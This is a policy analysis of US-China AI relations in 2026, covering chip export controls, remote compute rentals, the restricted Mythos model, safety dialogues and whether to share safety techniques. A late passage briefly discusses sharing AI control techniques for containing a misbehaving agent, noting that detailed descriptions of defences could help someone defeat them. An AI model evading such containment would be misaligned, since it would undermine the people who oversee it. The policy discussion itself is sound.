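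Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there served Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times.

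Access to models became an issue in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic shared Mythos only with selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A Chinese power company could use Mythos to find its own weak points before criminals did, but a Chinese intelligence agency could also use it to look for weak points in American power companies.

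Almost all Chinese models are open, so a limit on open models would mainly be a Chinese concession, though perhaps a smaller one than Americans expect. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, because it fears that the United States could use them against Chinese networks. An American negotiator could therefore make concessions in return for a step that China was about to take anyway. American businesses would also lose something, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models.

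Tariff cuts and access to minerals don't make AI models safer, so governments can only offer them in exchange for safety commitments. China has already linked minerals to chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls, then suspended the ban a year later as part of the trade truce. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, so the threat of a ban is serious for American manufacturers.

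### Whether an American lead makes safety easier

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants the United States to tighten those controls while holding narrow safety talks with China. He would leave export controls out of the talks, and doubts that tightening them would prevent cooperation. He thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions. The news site Domino Theory reports his argument that, with a larger lead, the United States could write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. McGuire helped to make the policy he is defending, and knows better than most of its critics how the controls work.

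His plan offers China little. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". A government that is behind and losing access to chips would be promising to slow down while its rival pulled further ahead. It might still report accidents, since it would give up little by doing so, but it would have much less reason to accept limits on training.

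Anthropic also supports tighter controls, but its May 2026 policy memo focuses mainly on competitive pressure. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so controls that slow them would also help its sales.

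The Mythos case gives the argument some support. Anthropic held the model back at a time when Chinese cybersecurity firms acknowledged having nothing comparable, as a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) notes. But a company with a lead over China may still hurry because of its American competitors. The lead may even make the follower less careful, because a Chinese laboratory two years behind has more reason to skip tests than one that is level. Whether a wider lead lowers the total risk then depends on whether the leader's or the follower's models are more dangerous, and the memo's argument covers mainly the leader's.

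Bessent agrees with part of this view. He told CNBC in May that the two governments would not be having the same discussions if China had been far ahead. His claim was about American leverage, and he did not explain what role export controls played in keeping the lead.

### Whether to trade controls for safety

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replied to Anthropic that sharper denial would make technical dialogue harder. He thinks Chinese officials will not talk candidly with a government that publicly attributes their country's AI progress to theft and loopholes. Firms like his advise companies that operate in both countries and benefit from calmer relations, which may affect how he weighs the downsides of confrontation. China did agree to the AI dialogue in May after three and a half years of chip controls, which is the best objection to his argument. But Triolo's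 point is about the quality of the talks, and a delegation can attend every session without saying anything useful.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would go further and consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not stop China from building powerful AI.

The main problem with his bargain is that China could reverse its half more easily than the United States could. If the United States shipped 100,000 advanced chips and China stopped reporting accidents a year later, Washington could refuse further sales but could not recover the chips. Licences for rented computing power would suit such a deal better, because the supplier could cut off a customer within days of a breach. But China might not accept them, because its companies would depend on machines that an American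 official could order switched off.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips, open models and access to American models out of the safety talks. They see the talks as a regular exchange of methods between technical experts, in which neither side makes concessions. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, under which each government would adopt a test or safeguard because it thought the measure was sensible, whatever the other did. Their model is the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, since neither president kept humans in control of the weapons only because the other had promised to.

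Parallel action works for steps a government wants to take anyway, but it does little for restraint in training, where each side would prefer to continue while the other slows. Keeping a subject off the agenda also requires the other side's cooperation. At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the Chinese delegation expressed a "firm stance" against American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Another ChinaFile contributor reports that critics expect Beijing to use new talks for the same purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the drift in Geneva on mismatched delegations. Better staffing might help, although technical experts can raise complaints about chips just as easily as diplomats.

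Chinese experts who favour cooperation tend to set their own condition. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May that any exchange of incident reports and testing methods must be mutual, and that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems designed by the United States alone. aisafetychina calls such views unofficial but influential in China's domestic debate. Cai also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

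Together, Cai's conditions would rule out much of current American policy, including the limits on rented computing power. An American official could fairly answer that reciprocity is turning into a demand for looser controls. China also restricts foreign AI. It has not approved any American model for use in the country, and MacCarthy reports that the authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing American surveillance. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University asks for less than Cai. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks, which would not require either side to make concessions on chips.

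### Chip and model measures in 2026

| When | American measure | What followed in the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| January | Approval of limited H200 sales | The presidents agreed on a dialogue in May |
| May, August and 5 November | Trump's approval of action against suspected chip diversion, which the Commerce Department delayed | The two sides agreed on an incident channel in September |
| 12 June | Order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models | The first session took place on 20 September |
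| 16 November | Rule on remote access to chips | Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November |

The H200 approvals came four months before the agreement on a dialogue, and no evidence has emerged that they were granted in exchange for it. MacCarthy and Schonander consider Anthropic's announcement of Mythos the turning point. If they are right, shared alarm over Mythos did more to start the talks than access to chips did.

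In June the American government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable for all users. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in mid-July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy attributes the order partly to suspicion that Chinese users could use the models to attack American infrastructure.

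That order makes it harder to keep export controls and AI safety apart, because Washington used export controls as a tool for AI safety. It also gave other governments reason to doubt any promise of access, since they could lose a model overnight. The dialogue began fourteen weeks later, well after the date Bessent had predicted, but nobody has shown that the order caused the delay.

The rule of 16 November closed the rental route. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access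 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence.

By a rough calculation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 American order required developers to report. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Under the threshold, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to test models or run small ones, but not to train a frontier model. That is a sensible limit for safety, though the rule exists to protect the American lead.

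The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department's export bureau had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift. McGuire called the rule the first good-faith effort in a year and a half to close loopholes. Its effect will depend on how strictly the department enforces it.

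### Why the Shenzhen summit went ahead

*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" within a day of the curbs being announced. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They still talked about AI, and neither government cancelled the dialogue.

One explanation is that the two sides had kept the subjects separate. In September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that national-security export controls were "off the table" in the trade talks. China's published list of results did not mention controls either. Chan found this omission strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University similarly described China's reaction in November as an effort to keep the AI dispute from affecting the truce.

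The other explanation is that both governments wanted the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and would have tolerated the chip dispute in any forum. China's conduct fits this better. Its commerce ministry connected chips with trade by saying that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, which Bloomberg took to mean the truce. Yet on 24 November China extended its pause on the minerals ban to 10 January, and a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. If keeping the AI talks separate from trade had been all that protected them, China could have retaliated in trade without disrupting the talks, but it held back in both.

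Beijing also had reasons to wait. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends on 17 February, more than five weeks after the end of the truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing still had many options and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Retaliation in November would have ended the truce before the rule had done much damage.

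The truce was in force throughout, so the events of November cannot show what would have happened without it. A fairer test would be whether AI officials would still meet if the truce lapsed. The presidents talked, but nobody has publicly confirmed that officials held the technical exchange planned for that month. Triolo's prediction that denial would harm technical dialogue is therefore unresolved. McGuire's weaker claim, that tighter controls need not end contact, has held so far.

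### How summits delay security controls

Trade and summit diplomacy have changed American security controls more visibly than those controls have changed the AI talks. In the clearest case, on 29 September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which added about 20,000 Chinese companies. A month later, Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and Washington agreed to suspend the measure for a year. Bessent said openly that this was in exchange for China suspending its rare earth licensing, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne, citing Reuters. The suspension of the American measure was to last until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

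The dispute over minerals continued after that exchange. By September 2026 Washington believed that Beijing had not fully kept the rare-earth promises it made in Busan, according to The Business Times' *US said to hold off on tariffs until after Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The United States had given up a control, which it could restore by order, in return for goods that China could slow down shipment by shipment.

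The evidence for other cases comes from unnamed officials. *Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025) cites a July 2025 *Financial Times* report that the administration had told the Commerce Department to hold back tougher controls to protect trade talks and a meeting with Xi. Lobbying by Nvidia also contributed to the decision.

Three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Six sources told Caputo and Curi that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled the action and had warned at the last meeting that it would "start a trade war with China". His department denied that Bessent had confronted him about it. Trump later defended the delay, saying that earlier action against one of the companies, Megaspeed, could have caused a "blow-up with China", according to CNN reporting cited in the Hindustan Times' *US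 tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. His explanation is good evidence that concern about relations with Beijing held back a security measure, although Lutnick may also have wanted to protect American chip sales.

Summits do not always soften controls. Before the Busan meeting, Trump wanted to discuss letting Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, but he dropped the subject after almost all his advisers, including Lutnick, opposed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China*. The remote-access rule came out as Trump was leaving for Shenzhen. By then the Republicans had lost the midterm elections, and a scandal linking Nvidia's chief executive to a Megaspeed employee had made inaction embarrassing. The timing may also have been deliberate, since Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before such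 meetings, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

These accounts attribute the delays to the truce, minerals or relations with Xi. None describes an official delaying a control to protect the AI dialogue, which is what critics of safety talks fear.

The Treasury wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, and the Commerce Department resisted it. This is surprising because a finance ministry might seem likely to give up security controls for commercial gain. Bessent is therefore asking Chinese officials for candid warnings about AI accidents while his department restricts their companies' computing power. He could offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for the warnings, but so far he has treated the two as separate. He told CNBC after the summit that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

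### Sharing safety technology

Testing methods, safeguards and verification tools can also pass from one rival to the other, and some of these also transfer AI capabilities. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the news outlet Semafor that AI talks with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. The danger varies greatly by technique.

A ChinaFile contributor proposes screening synthetic DNA as an early step in AI safety cooperation. Companies that make DNA to order would check whether a customer's sequence came from a dangerous pathogen. The check works whichever AI model helped the customer, and it reveals nothing about how any model works. Each country gains when the other adopts screening, because a terrorist could otherwise order from the country that did not screen. Only the list of dangerous sequences is sensitive, and governments could share it in encrypted form.

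Software flaws can be repaired without sharing the model that found them. If an American company used Mythos to discover a flaw in a widely used program, it could tell the program's developer, whose update would protect Chinese hospitals as well as American ones. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, so organisations that update slowly would be at greater risk until they installed the new version. Intelligence agencies on both sides may also prefer to keep some flaws secret.

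MacCarthy and Schonander favour sharing alignment methods, which make a model do what its users intend, and control techniques, which keep it inside a safe environment. Control techniques are the better candidate for sharing. They help a company contain a misbehaving agent without making the agent more capable, although a detailed description of one company's defences would help someone trying to defeat them. Alignment methods make a model more reliable for everyone who uses it, including an army. An American official who mainly fears an accident in a Chinese laboratory would want to share alignment methods, while one who mainly fears the Chinese military would not.

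A simple comparison can help with such choices. Let Δp be the amount by which sharing lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident in the rival's laboratories, H the harm such an accident would do to the sharing country, and L the yearly loss to that country from a stronger rival. Sharing pays without anything in return if

Δp × H > L.

If a containment method cut the chance from 4% to 3% and H were 200, the benefit would be 2. If L were 1, the United States should offer the method even if China offered nothing. If L were 3, the United States would need something worth more than 1 in return. The numbers are invented, but the "parallel" approach and Cai's reciprocity seem to suit different techniques. In the first case, insisting on an equal exchange would only delay a step that makes both countries safer.

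Verification tools lower risk only if states have made a promise that the tools can check. A device that reports a chip's location could help check compliance with a limit on training, but without such a limit it would mostly help the United States catch smugglers, and China would have no reason to want it. The remote-access rule creates a similar tool, because suppliers now have to ask whether Chinese companies own or control a foreign data center's customers, and the resulting records could show who is using large amounts of computing power. But the records would not cover data centers inside China, and Chinese companies will see them as policing.

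MacCarthy's proposal is more ambitious. A neutral technical body would set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and approved auditors would test American and Chinese models against them. Cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face could distribute foreign open models in the United States only if the models had passed. Developers would earn market access by making their models safer, so safety and trade would be more closely connected than in a deal linking incident reports to coal.

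China could object that American companies run most of those platforms, and that the United States would be using safety tests to control Chinese models abroad. China would probably want an equal say in choosing the auditors. Certifying an open model would give limited assurance, because a criminal could remove its safeguards afterwards.
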